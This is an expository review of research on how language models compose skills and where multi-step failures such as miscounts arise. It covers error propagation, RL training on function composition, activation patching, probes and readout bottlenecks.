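In the last row, the model writes that 28 + 5 is 34. The sum is wrong, but it happens to bring the calculation back to the correct answer.

Almost all values were correct near the start of the calculations, but almost none were near the end. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models could carry out single steps but could not plan and combine them.

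An excess of propagation errors over local errors is weak evidence that a model fails to combine steps. Suppose a model carries out each step correctly 98 per cent of the time, always passes the result on correctly, and never recovers from an error by luck. In a chain of 20 steps, the last value is fully correct in 67 per cent of runs. It has a local error, meaning the last step went wrong despite correct inputs, in 1.4 per cent. In about 31 per cent, it has a propagation error, meaning the last step was carried out correctly on a wrong input. Propagation errors are far more common even though this model combines its steps perfectly, because a single mistake makes every later value wrong.

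Dziri and colleagues had better evidence that the models were matching familiar pieces of calculation. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It solved almost all new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. The partial calculations in the test problems it solved had appeared in the training data more often than those in the problems it failed. A model that matches familiar pieces would show this pattern, but so would one that calculates step by step and is more reliable at the steps it has practised most. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations and describe their analysis of the written steps as correlational.

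On multiplication problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3 per cent of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the written steps. These answers can't have depended entirely on those steps. The model may have memorised parts of the products or worked some of them out in its activations. An evaluator who looked only for the first written mistake would have found a "failing step" in most of the successful runs.

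### Does failure grow with every step?

Dziri and colleagues added a mathematical argument that transformers may be inherently limited in long calculations. Let ε be the chance that a step turns a correct state into a wrong one, and c the highest chance that a step turns a wrong state back into a correct one. As the number of steps grows, the success rate can't stay above c/(c + ε). If ε is 1 per cent and c is 0.1 per cent, this limit is about 9 per cent.

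The result depends on c being small, which Dziri and colleagues assume because a calculation from a wrong value rarely gives the right result by chance. A model that checks its work doesn't have to rely on chance. If it has a 9 per cent chance of correcting a wrong state at each step, the limit rises to 90 per cent. A lower ε also helps because it allows many more steps before the limit matters.

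Rahmani gave a model a long series of commands that rearranged the values of five variables. The model had to copy each command and then state the new values. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands. Most failures began when the model copied a command wrongly, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command each time, the model was right in 90 per cent of cases after 128 commands, or about 99.9 per cent per step. The main weakness was therefore in copying the commands rather than updating the variables.

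Other replies address the claim that models only match familiar pieces. He and colleagues cite Redhardt and colleagues, who found that more data and larger models can help models succeed on unseen combinations if the training covers the possible combinations well enough. They also cite Chang and colleagues, who found that such coverage isn't always enough. The failures in *Faith and Fate* are therefore evidence about 2023 models and how they were trained, and don't establish a limit on all transformers.

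### Teaching the parts before the combining

If combining is a separate ability, a model should be able to learn the parts first and how to combine them later. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first taught it 25 functions that change a string, for example by removing its vowels. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model could not guess what they did.

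In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt problems and strengthens the behaviour that leads to correct answers. Some versions practised single functions and others practised pairs. For comparison, another version trained on its own correct solutions to pairs, a method called rejection fine-tuning. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in this second stage:

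| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 per cent but barely improved accuracy on combinations. Training on pairs improved accuracy even on combinations of four functions, from 1 to about 15 per cent. All versions of the model had learned the same functions in the first stage, so the differences come from the second-stage training.

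The benefit carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17 per cent of three-number problems. After practising combinations of string functions, it solved 35 per cent. A model that had practised combining string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

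Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the responses to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the responses ignored the combination, often analysing only one function, and over 35 per cent misunderstood its structure. After that training, no response ignored the combination, and the most common error was misapplying a single function. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* also finds that models need to recognise that a task is a combination and match each skill to its step.

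The sorting counted a mistake in a single function only if the model had understood the combination. Like the earliest-fault rule for visual puzzles, this hides later errors, so the model may also have had trouble applying the functions. If it applied each function correctly 90 per cent of the time, it would get three in a row right in 73 per cent of cases, far more than the observed 27 per cent. Rahmani's string test used functions from the same collection, so unfamiliar intermediate strings may explain part of the difference.

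### Writing down the step in between

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, studied a similar question with invented facts. They trained a small transformer on facts that link 2,000 entities through 200 relations, and on questions that combine two of them. The model learned all the single facts, but 5 per cent of these never appeared in a combined question during training.

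When the model had to give the final answer directly, it eventually learned to answer new questions that combined facts from the other 95 per cent, but even after millions of training steps it never learned to combine the facts it had seen only on their own. When the training questions also included the intermediate entity, the model reached almost perfect accuracy on the first kind of question within about 4,000 steps and improved substantially on the second.

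The model has learned the facts in the 5 per cent group only in isolation, as with "jump". Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to representations that don't match across layers, so a fact the model can recall when asked directly may be unavailable at the point where a combined question needs it. Once the model has written the intermediate entity, the second step is much more like an ordinary question about a single fact. Written reasoning may therefore help by putting each part in a form the model has practised, as well as by giving the model more computation.

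The model was largely unaffected when fewer than about a fifth of the second written steps in its training data contained errors, but errors in both steps did much more damage. These results come from small networks in which every entity is a single token. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in real tasks it is much harder to say which simpler skills a model has already learned.

### Where the training results disagree

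Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine skills. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic with renamed numbers, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. Accuracy on the chains improved substantially if the earlier training had included chains of two, but otherwise didn't improve at all, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

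Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, and even on three functions their model's accuracy started at about 5 per cent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a smaller model directly on chains of three or more, and it may have succeeded too rarely to learn. Neither study tests this explanation.

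*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) supports Yuan and colleagues. The researchers knew exactly what their model had seen in its initial training. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even when given many more attempts. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, rejection fine-tuning was less effective, because its early gains soon levelled off.

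Practice on combinations also helps with mathematics. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised pairs of problems where solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 73.7 per cent accuracy after this training, compared with 46.4 per cent after practice on the original problems. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 80.4 and 70.1 per cent. Training on combined questions had a similar effect in the double-gate experiments. Practising skills separately is less useful. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that became good at two mathematical skills through separate practice usually failed on problems that required both.

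The number of steps alone is a poor measure of how hard a combination is, because success also depends on how the steps fit together. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the structure of a model's solutions to Countdown during training. The model learned calculations that divide the work evenly between two branches before it learned long, lopsided ones. Even among calculations with the same number of levels, it continued to have trouble with those that put most of the work in the right-hand branch.

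He and colleagues compared training on single steps with training on combined problems, using operations on lists and other data structures. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert 4 at a given position in the list 1, 2, 3, while a combined problem asks for several insertions and deletions in a row. Training on combined problems improved performance on both kinds, but training on single steps did little for combined problems. The difference was greatest when the model had to merge results from separate branches. All versions of the model were almost perfect on the single steps of that task, but the accuracy of the version trained only on single steps fell to nearly zero on the whole task as the inputs grew.

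He and colleagues mainly scored final answers, because asking for intermediate results had lowered accuracy in preliminary tests. Their results show which kind of practice helps, but not where failed attempts went wrong. A model might have applied an operation wrongly to an unfamiliar list, or lost the correct list before the next operation.

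## Whether the model computes the steps the evaluator assumes

An evaluator who says that a model's recognition step failed assumes that the model has one, which it may not. A model could give every word in the fruit list a degree of "fruitness" and add up the degrees, without deciding which words are fruits. Suppose it gives "apple" and "cherry" 0.8 each, "grape" 0.6, "bowl" 0.1 and the other words 0. The sum is 2.3, which the model rounds to 2.

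This model adds correctly, but its answer is wrong because the fruits' scores are too low. If the evaluator asks about one word at a time, the model can still answer correctly every time, because every fruit scores above 0.5 and every other word below. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the model recognises fruits perfectly and adds badly. A program that counted the model's separate yes-or-no answers would return 3, but that would replace the model's procedure rather than correct its addition.

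### Changing one activation at a time

Researchers use activation patching to find out which steps a model computes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with its saved value. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for other layers and words shows where the information is at each stage.

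The method detects only what differs between the two prompts. To study the fruit count, an evaluator could pair the original list with one that replaces "grape" with "chair", which lowers the correct count from 3 to 2. In the first layers, copying the vector for "grape" into the altered list should raise the answer to 3, because the vector still represents the word itself. In the last layers, copying it should not change the answer, because the model has already moved the information to the end of the prompt. If the model computes whether the word is a fruit, it would do so in the layers between.

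Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into one with the wrong answer tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. As with step repair, changing one component at a time can miss a cause, either because the answer needs two components restored together or because another component can do the job of the one disrupted. Networks often have such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that when researchers disabled a component, others made up for about 70 per cent of its effect.

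Setting activations to zero is a cruder test and can wrongly suggest that they hold the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two cities as a country's capital. Zeroing 12 selected neurons (single numbers inside the MLPs) cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons contributed to the answer but held no detectable information about the particular country.

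### Looking for the intermediate fact

Khandelwal and Pavlick searched for the intermediate answer in two-step questions, such as Iraq in a question that leads from Taq-i Kisra to Baghdad. They used the logit lens, which converts a vector from any layer into word scores as if it came from the last layer. They recorded the intermediate answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. Their main analysis covers Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters on 12 tasks and uses only examples where the model got each step right separately.

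When the model also answered the combined question correctly, the intermediate answer on average peaked after the input and before the final answer, as expected from a two-step calculation, but the pattern varied greatly between tasks. When asked for the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the model nearly always formed the English opposite first, whereas it nearly always gave the birth year of a film's director with no detectable trace of the director. Even "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double" left different traces. In 82 per cent of all examples, the intermediate answer either ranked first or second at some point or never entered the top ten.

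The way the model represents inputs and answers best predicted the difference between tasks. The model has one vector for each token it reads and another for each token it can write. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed vector to every input in a task, such as every film title, brought each input close to its correct answer. The better this worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer. How well it worked explained 65 per cent of the variation between tasks, and the average for four other models was similar. They suggest that a model learns some combinations as direct links and works through the steps for the others.

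The correlation doesn't prove that the model computes answers by adding such a vector. It covers only 12 tasks, and three of them translate opposites into different languages. The fit may also be good only because the answers are alike. Most directors of well-known films were born in the twentieth century, so one shift towards a typical year would come fairly close for any film.

A missing trace is also weak evidence that a step is missing, because the logit lens finds only information stored in roughly the form the model uses for output. The traces looked similar with a second decoding method, but the fit explained only 30 per cent of the variation between tasks.

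If the model does go straight from *Cape Fear* to a birth year, neither step can explain a wrong answer. The model may know that Martin Scorsese directed the film and that he was born in 1942, yet use neither fact to answer. In that case, teaching it more directors' birthdays might not help.

A visible intermediate answer doesn't guarantee success, either. Differences in how clearly it appeared explained only 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy between tasks. It appeared less clearly on average when the final answer was wrong, but Khandelwal and Pavlick think this is mostly because the failures came from a different mix of tasks. Within many tasks, the intermediate answer also appeared clearly when the model failed.

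### Whether the model uses what it has formed

Khandelwal and Pavlick used activation patching to test whether the intermediate answer affects the final one. Suppose one prompt asks for the German word for the opposite of "hot" and another asks for the Spanish word for the opposite of "big". They would copy a vector from the German run, taken where "cold" appears most clearly, into the Spanish run. If the model forms the opposite and then translates it, the Spanish word for "cold" should become more likely.

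In tests of this kind, the expected new answer rose by 0.20 on average, while the original answer fell by 0.95. The rise is evidence that the model uses the opposite it forms, but the much larger fall suggests the patch also disrupted the calculation. The effects were smaller for questions about companies. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch may simply have carried over the other run's final answer.

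Yavuz made three small models give a question's intermediate answer instead of its final one. The final answer to one question was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and the intermediate answer was Simba. When Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a run that asked only for the film's main character, the answer changed to Simba. Across the three models, the answer began with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 such tests, and never when Yavuz copied the values of random neurons instead. The models also make this mistake without intervention, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

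Some of this effect was disruption too, since values copied from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the right answer's lead over the intermediate answer. The step also had no single location. In 17 of the 28 cases where the 12 neurons together reversed the model's preference, two separate groups of neurons could each reverse it alone.

### An intermediate answer that arrives too late

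A model can form the right intermediate answer and still fail because too few layers remain to use it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) after studying six open models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They read the activations with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation vector into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents.

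They could read the intermediate answer at the end of the song's name, mostly in the early layers, in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model and whether it had answered correctly. The final answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. It also appeared later in failures for three of the other models, but slightly earlier for the remaining two.

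Biran and colleagues tested the explanation with back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer back into an earlier layer of the same prompt to give the model more layers to finish the calculation. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions. That is an upper limit on the benefit, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to pick the layers. Some of the successes may also be luck, since a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer.

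In the LLaMA models, back-patching worked slightly better at the end of the prompt, where the second step happens, than at the end of the song's name. So a late first step is probably not the only problem.

A controlled experiment supports the idea that the later layers lack what the second step needs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, much as Yao and colleagues did. It failed on combined questions whenever the second fact had appeared in training only on its own. The lower layers formed the correct intermediate answer by layer 5. Those layers also find the final answer to single-fact questions, so the upper layers had learned only to convert an answer into output, not to look up another fact. When the researchers gave both halves the same weights, so that the model ran the same layers twice,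 it could answer every type of combined question.

The order of the steps becomes less clear in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. For two-step questions, the intermediate answer became readable before the final one, as Biran and colleagues had found. For four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate answer became readable at the question's subject only at layer 5.6.

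This early trace may not have determined Llama 3's answer. Disturbing the early layers at the end of the prompt affected the answer much less than disturbing them at the subject. In GPT-J, the weaker model, the end of the prompt mattered more. An evaluator who blames "the third step" of a four-step question therefore assumes an order that the model may not follow.

### Carrying "is a fruit" to another list

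The evidence for a separate recognition step is stronger in list tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues found this evidence by patching attention heads in Llama-70B. At the last token of a prompt, each head forms a vector called a query and compares it with a vector for every earlier token. The closer the match, the more attention the head gives to that token.

The researchers used one prompt that asked for the fruit in a list and another that asked for the vehicle in a different list, which also contained a fruit. They saved an attention head's query from the fruit prompt and inserted it into the vehicle prompt. The head's attention then moved from the vehicle to the fruit, although the text still asked for a vehicle.

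Changing one head often didn't change the answer, so they searched for a group of heads that together could. The 79 heads they found, less than 2 per cent of the model's total, are the filter heads mentioned earlier. When they copied the queries from all 79, the model ranked the item that fitted the copied condition above everything else in the list in 86.3 per cent of 512 tests. Copying queries from 79 random heads never worked.

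The filter heads encode the condition rather than a particular fruit. The transfer still worked in 80 per cent of tests when no item in the first list fitted its question. In 65 per cent of tests, adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model pick an item that was a fruit or a vehicle.

The same heads transferred a person's profession almost as well as a type of object (83.6 per cent), but nationality only half the time and rhymes hardly ever (4.1 per cent). The model may therefore use several different processes for what the evaluator treats as a single "recognition" step.

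### Why counting seems to use other machinery

Disabling filter heads damaged picking an item far more than counting, as mentioned earlier. The full experiment covered six tasks, with a separate search for the important heads in each, and used only questions that the intact model had answered correctly:

| Task | Accuracy with filter heads disabled | Accuracy with random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
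| Pick the one matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Pick it by its letter in a multiple-choice list | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first match | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last match | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The heads found for counting partly worked for picking items, but those found for picking items did not work for counting. Sen Sharma and colleagues infer that the tasks share some machinery and that counting probably also uses specialised parts, which the researchers have not identified.

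One possible reason is that a head's attention weights always add up to one. If the head attends equally to the matching items and ignores the rest, it gives each of two fruits a weight of a half, or each of three fruits a third. The result is an average of the fruits' vectors, which is useful for naming a fruit but doesn't directly show how many there are.

Another possible explanation is that the model sorted the items at an earlier word of the question, since the researchers cut the heads off from the list only at the last token. Backup heads may also have taken over.

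The two tasks may also need different kinds of recognition. To pick the one fruit, a model only has to find the item that seems most like a fruit. To count fruits, it must somehow determine how many items qualify, even when some are doubtful. Llama-70B picked the right item in 99.3 per cent of 1,024 questions but counted correctly in only 67.4 per cent. An evaluator can't treat 99.3 per cent as the model's hit rate when counting and blame all of its wrong counts on aggregation.

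### When the question comes before the list

When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question before the list, transferring the queries had almost no effect, although Llama-70B was just as accurate, at 99.3 per cent. With the question first, the model relies mainly on marks it gives the items as it reads them.

To test for these marks, the researchers replaced each item's vectors with vectors for the same word from a neutral text. The new vectors still represented "peach" or "bus" but carried no mark. Accuracy at picking the right item fell to 46.1 per cent when the question came first, but was still 96.1 per cent when it came last.

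The researchers could also plant a mark on the wrong item. They took each item's vectors from a run with a different question, choosing the questions so that only one item had been read as a match. They also copied activations from the end of a prompt with yet another question. When they copied these into the early layers, the model chose the marked item, even though it fitted neither that question nor the one in the model's own prompt. Planted marks had little influence when the question came after the list.

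The model switches only partly from one method to the other. When the researchers inserted queries saved from a question-first prompt into a question-last prompt, the queries still worked in 39.8 per cent of tests, so the filter heads carry some of the condition in both cases.

The same wrong answer could therefore have a different cause in each version of the prompt. If the question comes first, the model may have failed to mark "grape" when it processed the word. If the question comes last, the vector for "grape" may contain all the needed information, and the comparison at the end may have failed. An evaluator who locates the fault in one version has to test the other separately. This is still a conjecture for counting, because the experiments on marks only tested picking one item.

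Nearly all of this evidence about lists comes from cases where the model answered correctly. Testing only questions that Llama-70B had answered correctly excludes very few when the task is to pick one item, but it excludes a third of the counting questions. On those, the model may have selected the wrong items, or it may have selected the right ones and miscounted them.

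## Locating a counting failure in a model's activations

Suppose again that a model reads "dog apple cherry bus cat grape bowl" and answers 2. Researchers who look inside the model for the source of the error may find that the correct count, 3, is readable from the activations, that the model uses those activations to produce its answer, or that a fault in them caused this wrong answer. These three findings are easy to confuse, but a model can fail to use a count that researchers can read, and it can use a quantity in every run and still go wrong for an unrelated reason.

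### Reading a count with a probe

Researchers read a quantity from activations by training a simple classifier or regression called a probe. For the fruit count, they would run the model on several hundred lists, save the activation vector after a chosen layer at the last token of each prompt, and record the true count. Training a linear probe gives each number in the vector a weight so that the weighted sum is as close as possible to the count. The researchers then test the probe on new lists.

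Researchers often report a probe's result as R², the share of the variation in the true counts that the probe explains. A probe can have a high R² and still make many small errors. If counts from 1 to 10 are equally common and the probe's errors follow a bell curve, an R² of 0.91 means a typical error of 0.86, and rounding the probe's output gives the right count only 44 per cent of the time. With an R² of 0.99, rounding gives the right count 92 per cent of the time.

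A probe can also succeed without finding a count the model computed. It may track the length of the list, as in Venkatesh's test with repeated words, or do the counting itself. Suppose the vector holds seven numbers, 1 for each fruit and 0 for each other word. A linear probe can add them up and output 3 even if the model never adds them. The evaluator might then attribute the error to readout when the model failed at aggregation.

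### Readable but unused, and used but hard to read

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes can read from a model's activations with what the model uses. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes, which it eventually did without error. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and treats each square as a token. The model computes its answer from an extra token, called CLS, which collects information from the whole image.

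They then used activation patching between pairs of images, such as one with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed:

| Vectors | Layers | Can a probe read the total? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a shape | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| At a shape | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| At the CLS token | Middle | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| At the CLS token | Final | Yes | Yes |

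The first row comes from a shape present in both images. When Huang and Chang copied its middle-layer vector from the two-shape image into the one-shape image, the answer changed from 1 to 2, so the vector must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

It is less certain that this information was hard to read. The probe had to choose among ten totals, while the patching test in this example only had to distinguish one shape from two, so a rough signal could be enough for the patching test but too weak for the probe. Further tests fit this explanation. When the source image had four shapes and the other image had only one of them, patching that shape's vector raised the answer to 2, not 4.

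The final-layer result is a clearer case of readable information that the model doesn't use, because by that layer the answer no longer depends on the vectors at the shapes. In the fruit example, finding a correct 3 in a late vector at "grape" wouldn't show that the model had failed to read out its own count, because the answer may not depend on that vector.

### Finding records in a long text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, combined probes, ablation and patching to study counting. They scattered records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" through long essays and asked models how many records there were. The records all have the same form, so the main difficulty is finding them and keeping count.

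The study compared 12 models or pairs of related models, with and without written reasoning, on texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without written reasoning, median accuracy on the shortest texts fell from 100 per cent with 3 records to 30 per cent with 10 and zero with 20. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

To find out why, Shan and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on texts of about 10,000 tokens. Without written reasoning, the model has to combine the information just before it writes the number. At that point, the attention heads most involved in retrieval spread their attention widely over the records. With written reasoning, the model lists the records one by one, and before each new line certain heads attend mainly to the next record. In one example, about 90 per cent of the attention that a Qwen head gave to the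 records went to the next one.

Shan and colleagues then disabled these heads and compared the effects with those of disabling random heads in the same layers:

| Effect of disabling heads | Qwen, selected | Qwen, random | Gemma, selected | Gemma, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: average change in the count, as a share of the true count | 54.5% | 4.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| With reasoning: increase in failures to list the next record | 60 points | 10 points | 80 points | 6.7 points |
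| With reasoning: increase in wrong totals | 100 points | 36.7 points | 100 points | 56.7 points |

The selected heads clearly help the models find records. Disabling them had a less specific effect on totals, because they stayed disabled while the model finished its answer, and disabling random heads also did considerable damage. The tests with written reasoning used only ten prompts per model.

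Another of their tasks is closer to the fruit question. Each text contained ten records, some about cities and the rest about flowers, and the models had to count one kind. Written reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.3 to 96.0 per cent and Gemma's from 30.3 to 61.7 per cent. Qwen listed the correct next item in 16.5 per cent of cases with the retrieval heads disabled, and in 91.3 per cent with random heads disabled. However, each record states whether it concerns a city or a flower, so the task is more like counting labelled items than one where the model has to know that a grape is a fruit.

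### Reading the running count

A model that counts one item at a time needs some record of how far it has got. Shan and colleagues looked for this running count in the vectors at the end of each record in the text, and at the end of each line in the written list. Their classifier assigned each vector to the number from 1 to 10 whose average vector was nearest, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time:

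| Inputs | Records in the text, no reasoning | Lines of the written list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 selected inputs | 46% | 98% |
| Qwen, full set | 46% | 58.9% |
| Gemma, full set | 40% | 71.8% |

The 98 per cent figure comes from inputs for which Qwen had written a correct, complete, numbered list. The classifier may have relied partly on the written numbers, since the vector at the end of a line beginning with "7." can contain that 7. On the full set, where lists varied in format and length, the advantage of written reasoning was much smaller for Qwen.

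The vectors from runs without reasoning also show that a high R² can be misleading. A regression on Qwen's vectors reached an R² of 0.91 for the running count, yet the classifier identified the exact number less than half the time. Shan and colleagues then pushed the vectors in the directions that a similar regression associated with higher and lower counts, but the answers did not reliably move the same way. When a push meant to raise the count changed Qwen's answer from 3, the new answer was nearly always 2.

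Without reasoning, the representation of the total also depended on what the model was counting. When a classifier trained on vectors from just before the answer to city questions was tested on records about flowers, its accuracy fell by 17 points for Qwen and 15 for Gemma. With written reasoning, it fell by 2 points for Qwen and did not fall for Gemma. This dependence may help explain why models in the WhatCounts benchmark counted some kinds of item better than others.

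### Changing the running count and the answer

To test whether the model uses its record of progress, Shan and colleagues patched the vectors for a whole line of the written list. They used unnumbered lists so the model couldn't continue from a visible 5 to a 6. Suppose the model has just listed the fifth city, and the researchers replace the vectors for that line with those from a run that has just listed the sixth. If the model uses these vectors to track its place in the list, it should skip the sixth city and write the seventh.

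Qwen skipped a city as predicted in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. When the researchers put back each run's own vectors as a control, Qwen did this in 0 trials and Gemma in 2. After the skip, the models almost always continued with the correct next city. Patches in the other direction made Qwen repeat a city in 29 trials and Gemma in 22.

The vectors therefore guide the listing, but they need not contain a number. They also contain the name of the city on that line, and a model could continue the list by finding that city in the text and moving to the next record. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their patches transfer the record's content along with any count.

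Once the list is complete, the model takes its total mainly from it. When the researchers set the vectors at the original records to zero, accuracy stayed at 97 per cent for Qwen and 70 per cent for Gemma. When they did the same to the written reasoning, accuracy fell to 1 per cent for Qwen and 15 per cent for Gemma.

They also patched the answer state, the vector at the token just before the number. With a patch in the last layer, Qwen gave the other run's count in 95.8 per cent of tests without reasoning and 97.5 per cent with it. Gemma did so in 100 per cent without reasoning and 90 per cent with it. These high rates are unsurprising because the model computes its next token directly from this vector. The tests used only pairs of correct runs, so they don't show what was wrong with the answer state in a miscount.

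In a separate experiment, Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers to count characters. One learned to list the characters before giving a total and reached 95 per cent accuracy, while the other reached 21 per cent. Early in training, a classifier could always read the right total from the listing model's activations if the model was given a correct list. But when the model had to write its own list, it got only 12 per cent of the totals right, and 2 per cent of its lists were entirely correct. At that stage, its main weakness was evidently writing the list.

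### What a constant error per record can explain

Shan and colleagues suggest using the same formula for accuracy with written reasoning as for other tasks in which every step has to be right. If the model has an independent probability g of failing to retrieve each record and makes no other errors, it gets all N records right with probability (1 − g)^N, which is roughly 1 − Ng when Ng is small. With g at 1 per cent, accuracy is 90.4 per cent for 10 records and 81.8 per cent for 20.

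They fitted a version of the formula with a separate g for each text length and a small fixed chance of failure. It explained 92 per cent of the variation in median accuracy for record counts left out of the fitting. But they estimated g from the final answers, not from observed retrieval errors. A model that found every record and then skipped one in a hundred while counting would produce the same curve, so the good fit doesn't show which step failed.

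The formula also does not cover every failure. On texts of 100,000 tokens with a single record, Qwen3-32B was right in 14 of 30 cases with written reasoning and 22 of 30 without it. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, it ran out of output space, often because it kept repeating phrases. To measure retrieval errors directly, an evaluator could compare each written list with the records in the text and separately check whether the total matches the list.

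### A readable count behind a wrong answer

Garcia argues that counting often fails at the readout. In Qwen3-8B, a probe on an early layer gave the right count for 98.7 per cent of test prompts after rounding, while the model chose the right digit only 13.7 per cent of the time. Garcia compared the direction the probe uses to read the count with the output weights for the digits. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the match was at most 0.032 in any layer and on average about the same as for a random direction. The match for the token the model was about to write was 0.115.

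The count is therefore in a form that the digit weights barely respond to. But this doesn't prove that the model had finished counting. The probe already reached an R² of 0.977 in the first layer when it read the average vector at the animal names. The activations may contain information that the probe learned to combine into a count and the model did not, in which case the failure would be in aggregation.

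Retraining the digit weights raised accuracy to 60.7 per cent, but this doesn't settle the matter either. These weights act as a linear classifier on the last layer, so retraining them is much like training another probe. Accuracy after retraining was also uneven, at 92 and 100 per cent for prompts with counts of 1 and 2 but only 31 to 51 per cent for counts of 4 to 7.

The model failed partly because of format. In all 600 baseline prompts, its most likely next token was a non-digit, such as a space or a line break. When Garcia enlarged the digit weights without changing their directions, accuracy with a free choice of tokens rose from 0 to about 26.5 per cent, nearly the same as when the model had to choose a digit. Enlarging the weights therefore made the model write a digit without helping it choose the right one.

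The gap was also much smaller for more natural questions in the chat format, where the model was right 88.7 per cent of the time and the probe 96.3 per cent. Garcia's results are good evidence that the correct count can be readable from the activations when the model's answer is wrong, but the large gap depends on the prompt format.

Other researchers also point to late stages of the network. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, traces single-digit counting errors to the readout. For larger counts, *Count Me If You Can* reports that probes can still recover the number when the model answers wrongly, but that the average vectors for neighbouring high counts are three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts.

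Shan and colleagues found similar crowding in the answer state when the model answered without written reasoning. The noise relative to the distance between neighbouring counts was about eight times greater for counts of 8 to 10 than for counts of 1 to 3. A readout can hardly tell 8 from 9 reliably if their vectors overlap, so changing the output weights alone would not remove these errors.

### Adding partial counts

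Keeping each count small is one way to avoid crowded high counts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used vertical bars to divide lists of one repeated noun into parts. The model had to write the count for each part and then add the counts.

Dividing the list and asking for partial counts raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 38 to 95 per cent on lists of 11 to 20 items, and from 0 to 24 per cent on lists of 41 to 50. GPT-4o improved from 24 to 86 per cent on lists of 91 to 100 items. The models needed both the divisions and the written partial counts. Dividing the list without asking for partial counts generally made the open models worse, and simply telling models to count step by step gave little consistent benefit.

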